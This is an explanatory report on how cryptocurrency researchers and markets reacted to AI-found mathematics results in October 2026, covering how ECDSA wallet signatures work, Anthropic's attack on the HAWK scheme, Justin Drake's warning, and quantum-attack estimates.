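# How the Crypto Industry and the Bitcoin Market Reacted to OpenAI's October 2026 Mathematics Results

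## What protects a bitcoin and what OpenAI published

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published several hundred mathematical results that an unreleased AI model had found. Prominent researchers in the cryptocurrency industry warned that AI of this kind might break the mathematics that protects people's coins, but prices hardly moved. Bitcoin fell sharply in December, after other news.

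Bitcoin is the oldest and largest cryptocurrency. It has run since 2009 with no bank or company in charge. Thousands of computers around the world each keep a copy of the same public ledger, the blockchain, and follow the same rules for adding to it. Ethereum, the second largest cryptocurrency, protects most of its accounts with the same kind of digital signature as Bitcoin, and the October alarm was about that signature scheme.

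### How a coin is held and spent

A bitcoin is an entry in the ledger, not a file on its owner's phone. The entry records an amount that anyone who meets a certain condition can spend. That condition is usually a valid signature from one particular key. The owner keeps the private key, the secret number that authorises spending. It may be stored in an app, on a small device or on a sheet of paper, all of which people call wallets. The wallet uses the private key to compute the public key, which other people use to check the owner's signatures. FintecDaily's *OpenAI数学突破震惊币圈* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the alarm, explains that computing the public key from the private key is easy, but the reverse is close to impossible in theory.

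To make a payment, the wallet writes a transaction that lists the ledger entries to spend and the address that should receive the money. It runs the transaction through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the data. Bitcoin's main hash function gives 256 binary digits whether the input is one word or a whole library, and changing a single letter gives a completely different result. The wallet combines this fingerprint with the private key, which never leaves the wallet, to produce a signature. Most Bitcoin and Ethereum transactions use ECDSA, the elliptic curve digital signature algorithm, for this step. The wallet sends the transaction and the signature to the network, where every computer checks the signature against the public key and checks that nobody has already spent the same entries.

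Hash functions also hide many public keys. An address, the string of characters a payer types in or scans, is often a hash of the owner's public key. In those cases the ledger shows only the hash until the owner first spends from that address, so a thief who could work out private keys from public keys would have no public key to start from. Some types of address show the public key from the start.

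Once the network has accepted a payment, nobody can reverse it. Operators called miners gather new transactions into blocks, about one every ten minutes, and each block contains the hash of the block before it. Changing an old payment would change its block's hash and break the link to every later block. An attacker would have to redo the computing work behind all of those blocks faster than the rest of the network adds new ones. After a few blocks, merchants and exchanges treat a payment as final. Roberts (2026), in *A ‘Mathpocalypse’ is freaking out cyber and finance experts*, contrasts this with banks, most of which could reverse a transfer made by an AI-equipped hacker. Bitcoin has no institution that can do this. The network also checks ownership only by the signature, so a thief who had worked out a private key could sign as validly as the owner, and the ledger would record the theft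 as an ordinary payment.

### Easy to compute, hard to undo

The step from private key to public key uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that satisfy an equation of a particular form. A common classroom example uses the equation y² = x³ + 2x + 2 and keeps only remainders after division by 17, so every coordinate is a whole number from 0 to 16. Eighteen points are on this curve. One of them is (5, 1), because 5³ + 2×5 + 2 = 137, which leaves a remainder of 1, and 1² is also 1.

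A fixed rule "adds" any two points on the curve to give another. If G is the starting point (5, 1), adding G to itself gives 2G, which is (6, 3). Continuing to add G gives (10, 6), then (3, 1), (9, 16) and (16, 13), with no visible pattern. At the nineteenth step the sequence reaches a special "zero" point, and then it repeats.

Suppose Alice's private key is 13. Her public key is then 13G, which her wallet can compute without twelve additions. It doubles G to get 2G, doubles that to get 4G, doubles again to get 8G, and then adds 8G, 4G and G. These five operations give (16, 4), which Alice can show to anyone. Someone who knows the curve, the starting point G and (16, 4) can find the 13 by computing multiples of G until one equals (16, 4).

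Checking eighteen candidates by hand takes a few minutes. Bitcoin's curve, y² = x³ + 7, works with remainders after division by a 78-digit prime number, and its private keys are about as long. Doubling and adding still gets from the private key to the public key in at most about 500 operations, which take a phone a fraction of a second. Running through the multiples to find the private key would take something like 10⁷⁷ steps. Mathematicians have long known better methods, but the best published ones for ordinary computers still need about 2¹²⁸ steps, a 39-digit number and far more than all the computers in the world could carry out.

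The same small curve shows how a signature can prove that Alice knows her key without revealing it. Suppose the hash of her transaction is 8.

1. Her wallet picks a secret number for this signature alone, say 5, and computes 5G, which is (9, 16). The first half of the signature is the 9.
2. It multiplies that 9 by the private key, 13, and adds the hash, 8, to get 125.
3. It divides 125 by the secret number 5, using remainders after division by 19, the length of the cycle. In this arithmetic 125 counts as 11. So does 5×6, which makes 30, and the answer is therefore 6. The signature is the pair (9, 6).
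4. A stranger who wants to check it has the hash, the signature and the public key, and sees neither the 13 nor the 5. The stranger divides the hash, 8, and the first half of the signature, 9, each by the second half, 6, in the same arithmetic, and gets 14 and 11.
5. The stranger then adds 14 times G to 11 times the public key. The sum is (9, 16), and its first coordinate matches the 9 in the signature.

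If someone had altered the payment in transit, it would have hashed to a different number, and the last sum would have given a different point. Forging a signature for the altered payment would require the private key, which is hidden by the long series of additions on the curve.

Nobody has proved that the walk has to be long. Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed elliptic curves for cryptography in 1985, and the case for trusting them has been that decades of attempts produced no published shortcut for well-chosen curves. In the 1990s mathematicians found shortcuts for some special families of curves, which designers now avoid. A proof that no fast method exists for problems of this type would also settle the best-known question in theoretical computer science, by showing that P differs from NP. The evidence that a bitcoin is secure is therefore a record of failed attempts,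 and the strength of that evidence depends on who has tried.

By December the assumption looked weaker than it had in early October. *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, found a weakness in the mathematics of elliptic curves as cryptographers use them, and that OpenAI reached most of the same result a month later. The article adds that this is not a demonstrated break of Bitcoin. *OpenAI and Anthropic discover cryptographic flaw with AI* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the work needed no quantum computer and led the US National Security Agency to recommend an immediate move to newer standards. Anthropic and OpenAI are restricting access to the details of this work, which is separate from what OpenAI published on 6 October.

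### The release of 6 October

OpenAI's brief announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, attributes the results to an "internal frontier model" and points to the papers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI had consulted a group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton on how to publish the results. It said the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a service that any paying customer can use.

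OpenAI's announcement gives no totals. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. FintecDaily gives 377 results, and The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* gives "more than 300". The repository numbers its groups of papers up to at least 376, which may explain FintecDaily's figure. The rest of this report uses 372.

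OpenAI says its model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, though they think the most celebrated one, on the Riemann zeta function, needed far more computing than the rest.

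The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on the same construction. By 10 October the company had repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research at this level.

None of the three withdrawn papers came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. About 45% of all the papers did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language. The check confirms a proof of the statement in the code, which may differ from the statement in the paper. Xena gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it does not rule out zero. In about 38 of 290 cases in the release, the code does not state the paper's main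 theorem, and OpenAI had never said that it did. One of these papers claims to settle an algebra question from 1960, but its code proves a lesser result from the same paper.

The papers cover most areas of mathematics. In number theory, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Earlier proofs had ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver of that region. Another paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that the same is true for whole-number solutions.

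*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a partial catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, 37 in combinatorics and 26 in other areas such as logic, probability and quantum computing. The best known result is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, if P differs from NP, no fast method can find even a good approximate answer to many optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

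No paper in the release attacked ECDSA. Roberts says the documents describe no new way to hack computers, and Aaronson, who was asked repeatedly, knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. Some of the titles could still worry a reader who saw only a list of them. One paper concerns "exact quantum factoring", and factoring large numbers is the best-known threat that quantum computers pose to encryption. But Peter Shor showed in 1994 how a quantum computer could factor, and Roberts rejects the reports that the release brings such a machine closer. Another paper is about elliptic curves. It supports the result on equations with solutions in fractions, which are infinite in number, whereas a wallet uses a finite set of remainders and relies on a different problem.

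A third title describes a faster method for Subset Sum, the problem of picking numbers from a list so that they add up to a given target. The previous record for the worst case, set in the 1970s, was about 2^(n/2) steps for a list of n numbers. The new method takes about 2^(0.49n) steps, which is about half as many for a list of a hundred numbers.

### Why results in other fields alarmed people who hold crypto

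These papers bear on the security of a bitcoin wallet only indirectly. Before October, the usual reason given for trusting the elliptic-curve problem was that very good mathematicians had looked for a shortcut for decades and had not published one. Experts had also worked for years, in some cases for whole careers, on many of the problems on OpenAI's list before a machine settled them, typically for less than the price of a laptop. That made decades of human failure somewhat weaker evidence that a problem is safe to rely on. Roberts says the algorithms may hold up for years, but if they contain flaws, somebody with the new tools will find them sooner or later. Outside the crypto industry, The Information reported concern among some of the world's leading cryptographers.

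How far the inference holds depends on the kinds of questions the model settled, which were mixed. Many of the headline results confirmed what specialists already believed. Moshkovitz had never doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, though many colleagues did. Aaronson says the truth of another result, that computers with very little memory gain nothing from tossing coins, "was never in serious doubt". A shortcut from public keys to private keys would go against expert opinion. It would also have to be an actual method, whereas most of the release consists of proofs that something is true. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results.

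Some of the results did contradict what experts expected. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had asked whether a quantum computer could carry out every possible operation if it could consult the right source of ordinary yes-or-no answers. Most people in the field thought it couldn't, but the model proved that it could. It also found a way to multiply very large whole numbers in fewer steps than a limit that had stood since the 1960s.

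That multiplication method is also an example of how far a theoretical breakthrough can be from a usable tool. The old running time grew in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of digits. The new one raises the logarithm to a power of about 0.9999999999999, and Aaronson does not expect the related method for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, to see practical use any time soon. The danger to a wallet from a faster method would depend on the size of the gain. A shortcut that cut 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹²⁰ would be major news in mathematics, but it would still leave too many steps for anyone to steal a coin. Aaronson does expect practical value later, once people understand the new ideas well enough to apply them elsewhere. At the time of the release, hardly anyone understood any of the proofs, and Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without help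 from an AI.

The release was therefore good evidence that a long record of human failure to solve a problem is a weaker guarantee of its difficulty than it used to be, but only slight evidence that this particular problem has a shortcut. People who hold crypto had reason to take even slight evidence seriously, because they cannot get stolen coins back. Justin Drake, a researcher at Ethereum, asked the industry to begin preparing calmly, and FintecDaily notes that he did not claim anyone had broken anything. Six days after the release, Roberts found "barely a ripple" in the market.

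## The warning that AI could break wallet signatures, and the case against it

Drake posted his warning on X on 7 October, the day after OpenAI's release. He had spent months warning the industry about quantum computers, and in March he had co-written a paper with Google's quantum computing researchers. This time he argued that AI might find a mathematical break, a method that recovers private keys from public keys on an ordinary computer. He said this might happen before Q-day, the day a quantum computer can first break the public-key cryptography now in use.

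*Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* (Stone, 2026) reports that Justin Drake told holders to "brace for the possibility" that AI could break elliptic curve cryptography "in the worst case in months not years". "Months" was therefore the earliest he thought possible, and he named no method that could do it. Some coverage left out the "worst case" qualifier. *Initiate 'bunker mode' to protect crypto from AI, says Justin Drake* (Wise, 2026) describes his post, which drew millions of views, as a prediction that AI will break the cryptography within months. Because nobody can rule out such a break and the loss would be severe, a worst-case warning needs much less evidence than a prediction, which would need some sign that a method is within reach.

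### From fallen beliefs to wallet signatures

An AI had just overturned beliefs that mathematicians had held for decades, and Drake saw no reason to assume that the remaining ones were safe. Wallets rely on both elliptic curves and hash functions, and he thought AI was more likely to break the curves, which ECDSA depends on. Elliptic curves have a rich structure that a clever method might exploit, whereas designers build hash functions to have as little structure as they can.

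The release gives only mixed support to the first part of this argument. The results that matter for a wallet are new algorithms, and Aaronson's selection of highlights includes several. One multiplies two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, down from the previous record of about n^2.37. The method is completely different from earlier ones, but the gain is modest. For tables with a thousand rows, the exponents alone imply a speed-up of a little over two times.

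Another result is closer to what a thief would need. It gives a way to estimate the number of ways to pair off everyone in a group when only certain pairs are allowed. Until October, nobody had a method for the general problem whose running time stayed manageable as the group grew, and this is the first. But no security system relied on that problem being hard, and mathematicians had solved a large special case in the early 2000s. The quantum result that Aaronson and Kuperberg had not expected is the closest on Aaronson's list to showing that a supposedly impossible task is possible, but it depends on a source of yes-or-no answers that the paper gives no efficient way to build.

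Drake's point about structure is better supported. In the earlier signature example, the stranger's check succeeded because points on the curve add in a regular way, so 14 times G plus 11 times the public key gives the right point whoever does the sum. This kind of signature scheme depends on that regularity, but a hash function doesn't need it. Bitcoin's main hash function, SHA-256, splits up its input and mixes it through 64 rounds so that no usable pattern remains.

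Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had drawn a similar contrast in July in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026). He compared designing symmetric ciphers, which scramble data much as hash functions do, to driving a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement. Extra intelligence probably won't do much to untangle the result. Public-key cryptography needs tidier problems, and people have found only a handful that are suitable, including the elliptic-curve problem. Green thought that too few people had studied these problems, even the older ones, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remained.

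### HAWK, a signature scheme that did fall

Green was writing about Anthropic's announcement on 28 July that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme. HAWK is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. It had reached the third round of a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose standards much of the world adopts.

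Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the HAWK signature scheme had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to cut its effective key strength roughly in half. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a private key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The designers had provided that version as a challenge for attackers, not for real use. The larger versions remained impractical to attack. Doubling the size of HAWK's keys could have restored its strength, but the scheme's main appeal was its small size and speed.

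Hawk's designers withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the finding appeared on NIST's public mailing list, according to a timeline reconstructed by the research team Qtonic Quantum (2026). A cryptographer had confirmed the result within about five hours. The designers had known about the attack since June, when Anthropic showed it to them. NIST now lists the scheme as withdrawn, and Hawk's website describes it as a scheme that "was intended to be secure".

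The attack on HAWK put no bitcoin at risk, because Bitcoin does not use HAWK, and neither did any other production system. Bitcoin's ECDSA signatures rely on a different mathematical problem, and Anthropic says the attack does not carry over even to other lattice schemes.

HAWK is still the best public evidence from before October for Drake's worry, because an AI found a flaw in it that specialists had looked for and missed. A gain of the same size against Bitcoin's signatures would halve their strength in bits, cutting the steps needed to recover a private key from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴. Bitcoin's miners together compute far more than 2⁶⁴ hashes every second. Their chips can't do arithmetic on curves, but a rich and determined organisation could build machines that do. An improvement that left HAWK's larger versions out of reach would therefore be a disaster for Bitcoin, even though mathematicians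 would still class the problem as hard.

The same model's work on other targets fits Drake's distinction fairly well. It achieved less than a tenfold improvement against the hash function SHA-1. It sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic, by 200 to 800 times, but that attack still needs about 2^89 operations and doesn't affect the full cipher. Two less common ciphers, LEA and Serpent, are exceptions. They have no more algebraic structure than AES, yet the model found practical attacks on cut-down versions of both. Those attacks also stop well short of the full ciphers.

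HAWK was also an easier target than ECDSA. Experts had reviewed it for two years, compared with four decades for the elliptic-curve problem, and young schemes often fail without help from AI. SIKE, an earlier candidate in NIST's process, could be broken in an hour on a laptop. In the HAWK attack, the model applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, and used no fundamentally new mathematics. Green found that particularly concerning because AI does this kind of work well. It is less of a worry for ECDSA, since people have been applying the known tools to elliptic curves since the 1980s, and just applying them more thoroughly should reveal less there.

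OpenAI's release weakened that reassurance. In July, the public record showed a model that was very good at combining other people's ideas, but by the second week of October there was evidence that a model could also come up with its own. Moshkovitz told Aaronson that the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called the construction "some alien craziness". The faster method for multiplying tables of numbers also took a new approach.

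### Who took the warning seriously

In July, Green wrote that he wasn't panicking and that there was no better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world was already replacing its old public-key systems. By October, he feared that cryptographers might lose public-key cryptography altogether.

His July post briefly mentions that possibility, calling it "Minicrypt", the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo's term for a hypothetical world in which hash functions remain secure but nobody can build public-key encryption. Such a world would harm the web more than Bitcoin. Browsers use public-key encryption to agree on a secret key with a website they have never contacted before. A blockchain needs only signatures, which cryptographers know how to make from hash functions alone. Green's fear is therefore broader than Drake's, but Bitcoin could survive even the worst version of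 it if the network changed its signatures in time.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied to Drake the same day. He asked the industry to take the risk from AI-accelerated mathematics seriously and to rely less on "potentially AI-vulnerable cryptography", as well as on cryptography that quantum computers threaten. He did not recommend that anyone "scramble to move their funds to new wallets today". His position was close to Drake's proposal for a gradual move of funds, which Drake called bunker mode, but Buterin put less emphasis on timing.

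### "No evidence whatsoever"

Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, gave the most direct rebuttal. He said he saw "no evidence whatsoever" that the mathematics behind wallet signatures had weakened. Lucien Bourdon of Trezor, which makes small devices for storing private keys, said he knew of no credible published advance toward breaking it.

Both men were right about the public record in October. That record is unusually clear because a working break would be very easy to check. Green makes the same point about HAWK, since anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered keys. Someone who could recover Bitcoin's private keys could prove it in seconds by signing a message with a key nobody had given them, and no one had done so. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, surveyed the evidence later that month and found that nothing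 in widespread use had been broken.

Birch thought software flaws were the more immediate danger. The start-up AISLE used AI to find all twelve flaws fixed in a January update to OpenSSL, a code library that secures much of the internet. Some of them dated from 1998. In September, AI agents helped set two records for factoring large numbers within sixteen days by rewriting an existing method to run on many graphics chips, with no new mathematics. A wallet app with a faulty random-number generator can expose its owner's keys even when the elliptic curve it relies on is sound. On the evidence of October, coin owners worried about AI had more reason to fear such software flaws than a break in the curve itself.

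None of this answers Drake directly, because his claim was about what AI might find next, not that the mathematics had already weakened. His statement and Lindell's can both be true. Nobody has proved these problems hard, and as benwr (2026) notes in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*, somebody could in principle find a fast method tomorrow.

Haseeb Qureshi, a partner at the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, gave a 95% chance that everything would be fine and sketched how the networks might recover if it wasn't. He had first called Drake's warning sober, and later criticised it as doomerism. His figure fits the first judgement better. A 5% chance of serious trouble is enough to justify careful preparation, which is most of what Drake asked for. Qureshi could fairly object to the warning's tone, since people on social media are more likely to repeat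 "months not years" than "in the worst case".

OpenAI's success rate offers a rough comparison with the 5%. The model fully solved about 234 of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried, or 6%. If the elliptic-curve problem were like the others, 6% would be a crude estimate of the model's chance of settling it in one round of attempts. But for most of those problems, a proof in either direction counted as a success, whereas a thief needs a fast method to exist, and there may not be one. That lowers the estimate, while better models and repeated attempts raise it. Nobody has a good way to say by how much, and the 95% is best read as one informed investor's judgement.

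### The missing cryptography papers

Drake was also concerned because the release covered most of mathematics but contained no cryptography, which he found suspicious. His critics replied that the lack of a cryptography paper was not evidence of anything.

Birch asked "where's the cryptography?" too, after reading Aaronson's post of 7 October. According to Birch, Aaronson also wrote that he had heard from sources that the big AI companies had quietly begun testing whether their latest models could break important cryptographic protocols. Birch then asked why a company that succeeded would tell anyone. His example is the Zimmermann telegram of 1917, in which Germany proposed an alliance with Mexico against the United States. Britain had decoded the telegram but could not say so without prompting Germany to change its codes, so British intelligence made it look as though the text had leaked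 in Mexico before using it.

An AI company has more respectable reasons to keep quiet. Anthropic withheld the HAWK attack for at least four weeks while it talked to the designers, even though nobody was using HAWK. When it published the attack, it urged researchers to consider how to respond if a model found one with immediate real-world effects. Any responsible company that could break Bitcoin's signatures would withhold the result for much longer than a month, so the silence Drake noticed is what one would expect if OpenAI had found a way to do so.

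The absence of cryptography from the release is also what one would expect if OpenAI had found nothing. The release contained only successes, so outsiders could not distinguish a failed attack on ECDSA from one that was never attempted. It was slightly odd that the release also lacked harmless cryptography, such as proofs that a scheme is secure. OpenAI may have set the whole field aside to handle separately, which would be sensible whatever the model had found there. The critics were right that outsiders could learn almost nothing about ECDSA from the absence.

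By late November, Aaronson had written that the companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells", and predicted that some of their undisclosed algorithms would break systems now in use. Many readers took this to mean that the companies had already broken the internet's encryption. Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, called such talk irresponsible rumour-mongering, and a *Financial Times* newsletter called Aaronson's post "very annoying".

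Part of the secret came out on 30 November, with some help from Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano. Anthropic had briefed him and others on a forthcoming paper, and he posted a hash of its title so that he could later prove he had known it. A hash hides its input only if nobody can guess the input, and a reader used two AI models to try plausible titles until one matched. The paper concerned lattice schemes of the kind meant to replace today's cryptography, and its method needs a quantum computer. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, considered it a huge development but no imminent danger to current encryption. He had "no specific information" about anything more urgent, only many rumours that he could neither trace nor entirely dismiss.

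Some of those rumours had a basis. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, reports that the official warnings of early December followed non-public findings by both OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the lattice paper. As far as anyone could tell, "cracked" was the wrong word for these findings, which include the weakness in elliptic curves that Anthropic found in October and OpenAI largely reproduced a month later.

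If OpenAI reached the result in November, it cannot have been hiding it on 6 October, so nothing supports Drake's suspicion about that release. He was right about the general habit of withholding results. At some point in the same month that Lindell saw no evidence whatsoever, a company had some that he could not have known about, and the public did not learn of it for weeks. By 2 December Drake was again warning that AI could expose weaknesses within months. This time he could cite a reported result, though EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* notes that it is not practical today.

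## How a mathematical break differs from a quantum attack

In late October Minfin, a private Ukrainian financial news site, published *Чи зможе ШІ зламати біткоїн раніше за квантовий комп’ютер* ("Could AI break Bitcoin before a quantum computer does"). Its summary describes a mathematical breakthrough that might get around the protection on digital assets long before quantum machines are fully working.

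A mathematical break could come before a quantum attack, because it requires only a new idea, while a quantum attack can't happen until someone builds a capable quantum computer. The two also differ in other ways, so preparing for one does not fully prepare anyone for the other.

### The machine a quantum attack needs

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can hold a blend of the two, and a well-chosen program makes the blends reinforce right answers and cancel wrong ones. Shor's algorithm uses this effect to find hidden cycles. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from factoring. When the powers of 18 are divided by 77, the remainders begin 18, 16, 57 and reach 1 after thirty steps, then repeat. Knowing the length of this cycle makes it easy to work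 out that 77 is 7 × 11. For a number with hundreds of digits, no known method lets an ordinary computer find the cycle's length in a reasonable time, but a large enough quantum computer could. The step from a private key to a public key hides a similar pattern, and finding it would reveal the private key.

No existing quantum computer is close to the size needed to attack Bitcoin's curve. Qubits make frequent errors, and the attack takes tens of millions of resource-intensive operations. Designers therefore combine many physical qubits, the ones on the chip, into one reliable "logical" qubit. The recent estimates of how many logical qubits the attack needs are fairly close, ranging from about 1,200 to 1,500. They differ mainly in how many physical qubits each logical qubit needs.

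Google's estimate comes from the March paper that Drake co-wrote, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026). The paper puts the requirement at fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, down from about 9 million in an earlier estimate. It assumes that one operation in a thousand goes wrong and that each qubit connects only to its four nearest neighbours, so the machine would be a much larger version of chips Google has already built. The full computation would take 18 to 23 minutes. The first half is the same for every wallet, so an attacker could run it in advance and need only 9 to 12 minutes once a public key appeared. That is close to the average gap between Bitcoin's blocks, so the attacker could sometimes steal a payment before the network recorded it.

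In October, Pappalardo and colleagues estimated that a much smaller machine, with 29,588 "cat qubits" (a type of qubit named after Schrödinger's cat), could recover a Bitcoin private key in 61.8 minutes. Nine of the ten authors work at Alice & Bob, a French start-up developing cat qubits. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) cites an earlier cat-qubit design by Gouzien and colleagues that needed 126,133 qubits and nine hours.

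The October design uses about as many logical qubits as one of Google's two versions, but it needs only about 20 physical qubits for each, against more than 300 for Google's. Most of the saving comes from assuming that bit-flips, errors that swap a qubit's 0 and 1, will be rare enough to leave uncorrected. The design therefore needs far fewer spare qubits. Putting more energy into the design's cat qubits makes bit-flips exponentially rarer, while phase-flips, which change how the 0 and 1 combine, become only proportionally more common.

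Their estimate assumes no bit-flips during the computation, which in practice means qubits that go about a hundred years without one. Even for an easier test problem, the design would need qubits that last about two months, which the authors acknowledge is far beyond anything measured. If the qubits lasted only an hour, factoring a standard 2,048-bit number would take 45,000 of them, roughly twice as many. The paper gives no corresponding figure for Bitcoin's curve.

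Pappalardo and colleagues call their Bitcoin figures upper bounds because they reused components designed for factoring rather than designing new ones for the curve. The requirement could therefore fall further without better hardware. InternetUA's *Вчені оцінили злом криптографії біткоїна квантовим компʼютером в 62 хвилини* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the paper, rightly notes that the result is theoretical and that no machine with these characteristics exists.

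### Why one forecast names 8 March 2028

According to InternetUA's *Названо дату, коли квантові комп’ютери можуть зламати захист Біткоїна* (2026), the September update of a project called the Quantum Doomsday Clock named 8 March 2028 as Q-day, when quantum computers might become able to attack Bitcoin's signatures. The project assumes an attack needs about 1,673 logical qubits. It expects RSA-2048, a widely used encryption scheme that relies on factoring, to become vulnerable in about 2029.

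The project gets its date by assuming that quantum machines will keep growing at the pace they have so far, measured largely in physical qubits. Babbush and colleagues argue that counting qubits is a poor way to measure progress at this stage. Companies are still trying several very different kinds of hardware. Progress also comes in jumps, for example when a team gets errors low enough for error correction to work, and doubling the number of unreliable qubits on a chip may bring it no closer to breaking a key.

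The estimate of how many qubits an attack needs also changes. Google's paper had already lowered it to 1,200 logical qubits six months before the clock's update. However, InternetUA cites NIST's view that an attack may need millions of physical qubits with very low error rates, and that suitable machines could be years or even decades away. The clock's date of March 2028 could easily be wrong by years, and could be either too early or too late.

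Still, people who forecast a quantum attack can base their forecasts on measurements. Nobody has published a comparable forecast for a mathematical break, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The best published attack has needed about 2¹²⁸ steps for decades. Extrapolating from that record would predict no change, even on the day before a breakthrough. Drake did not base his worst case on a forecasting model of this kind.

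### An idea and ordinary computers

According to Chae (2026) in the Korean news report *비트코인·이더리움 서명, 양자컴퓨터보다 AI가 먼저 뚫을 수도…드레이크 ‘벙커 모드’ 촉구*, Drake defined "broken" as recovering a private key in about a week on hardware that an attacker could obtain, such as a large cluster of graphics chips. A method that needed 2¹⁰⁰ steps would not qualify, although it would be hundreds of millions of times faster than today's best method.

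AI companies and cloud providers already own clusters of this kind, and other people can rent time on them. Some mathematical attacks need much less computing power. Anthropic's model recovered working keys for two of the smallest HAWK challenges in a few hours on a single server, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026).

The first quantum computer able to attack Bitcoin would probably belong to a government or to a company now building such machines, like Google, IBM or PsiQuantum. Its owner would have to choose targets, because one machine could recover about 23 keys a day at the speed Alice & Bob's researchers estimate.

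A mathematical break that only just met Drake's definition would at first be slower than a quantum attack, with each cluster breaking one key a week. But attackers could run the program on several clusters at once, and other people could improve it. The program would also be easy to copy, so one leak could give the method to anyone able to pay for the computing.

Keeping the method secret might not help for long. While Anthropic was working on HAWK, a separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack the same scheme with a different mathematical approach. OpenAI reproduced most of Anthropic's elliptic-curve result in about a month. These are only two cases, but they suggest that a company that withholds a discovery may have only weeks or months before a competitor finds it with its own model. The first owner of a suitable quantum computer could keep its lead longer, because a rival would have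 to build a machine as well as learn the method.

### How much warning each would give

Researchers have proposed a series of test problems, from 6-bit keys up to Bitcoin's 256 bits, to give warning of a quantum attack. Babbush and colleagues doubt that the warning would be reliable, although people often assume that small keys would fall years before larger ones. A team might solve all the difficult engineering problems before it tried even a 32-bit key, and could then reach 256 bits soon afterwards. By the time anyone demonstrated a 32-bit attack in public, it might already be too late to start replacing signatures.

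They also expect companies to publish less as they get closer to a working machine. They withheld the design of the attack from their own paper and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, a kind of mathematical certificate that lets outsiders check that the design exists without seeing it. They think the first sign of a capable machine could be thefts on the blockchain. Holders can therefore follow progress in quantum computing for years and still get no clear signal when such a machine arrives.

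A mathematical break might not give even a general warning. It could arrive in stages, as a series of published improvements that each cut the number of steps an attack needs, which would give everyone time to react. It could also arrive all at once, and the warning would then depend on who found it and what they chose to do. HAWK's designers, for example, had several weeks' notice.

In early December, US agencies issued a vaguer warning that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the accompanying guidance that the discovery works on ordinary computers and concerns 256-bit elliptic curves, the size Bitcoin uses, but no official had confirmed this.

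### What each could break

Engineers preparing for Q-day know what they have to replace, because cryptographers have known since 1994 which systems Shor's algorithm threatens. These include RSA, the older Diffie–Hellman method for agreeing on secret keys, and every scheme that relies on the elliptic-curve problem. Switching to another curve would not help, and a longer key would only force the attacker to use a larger quantum computer. Hash functions are much less vulnerable. Babbush and colleagues find no credible quantum threat to Bitcoin mining or to public keys that remain hidden behind a hash.

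No such list exists for a mathematical break, because its targets depend on what somebody discovers. A new method might work on one family of curves but not on others, as the shortcuts found in the 1990s did. It might break elliptic curves but not RSA, or break a scheme that no quantum computer threatens. Drake's argument about structure is a reason to expect trouble with curves before hash functions, but it can't be used to predict which structured problem would fail first.

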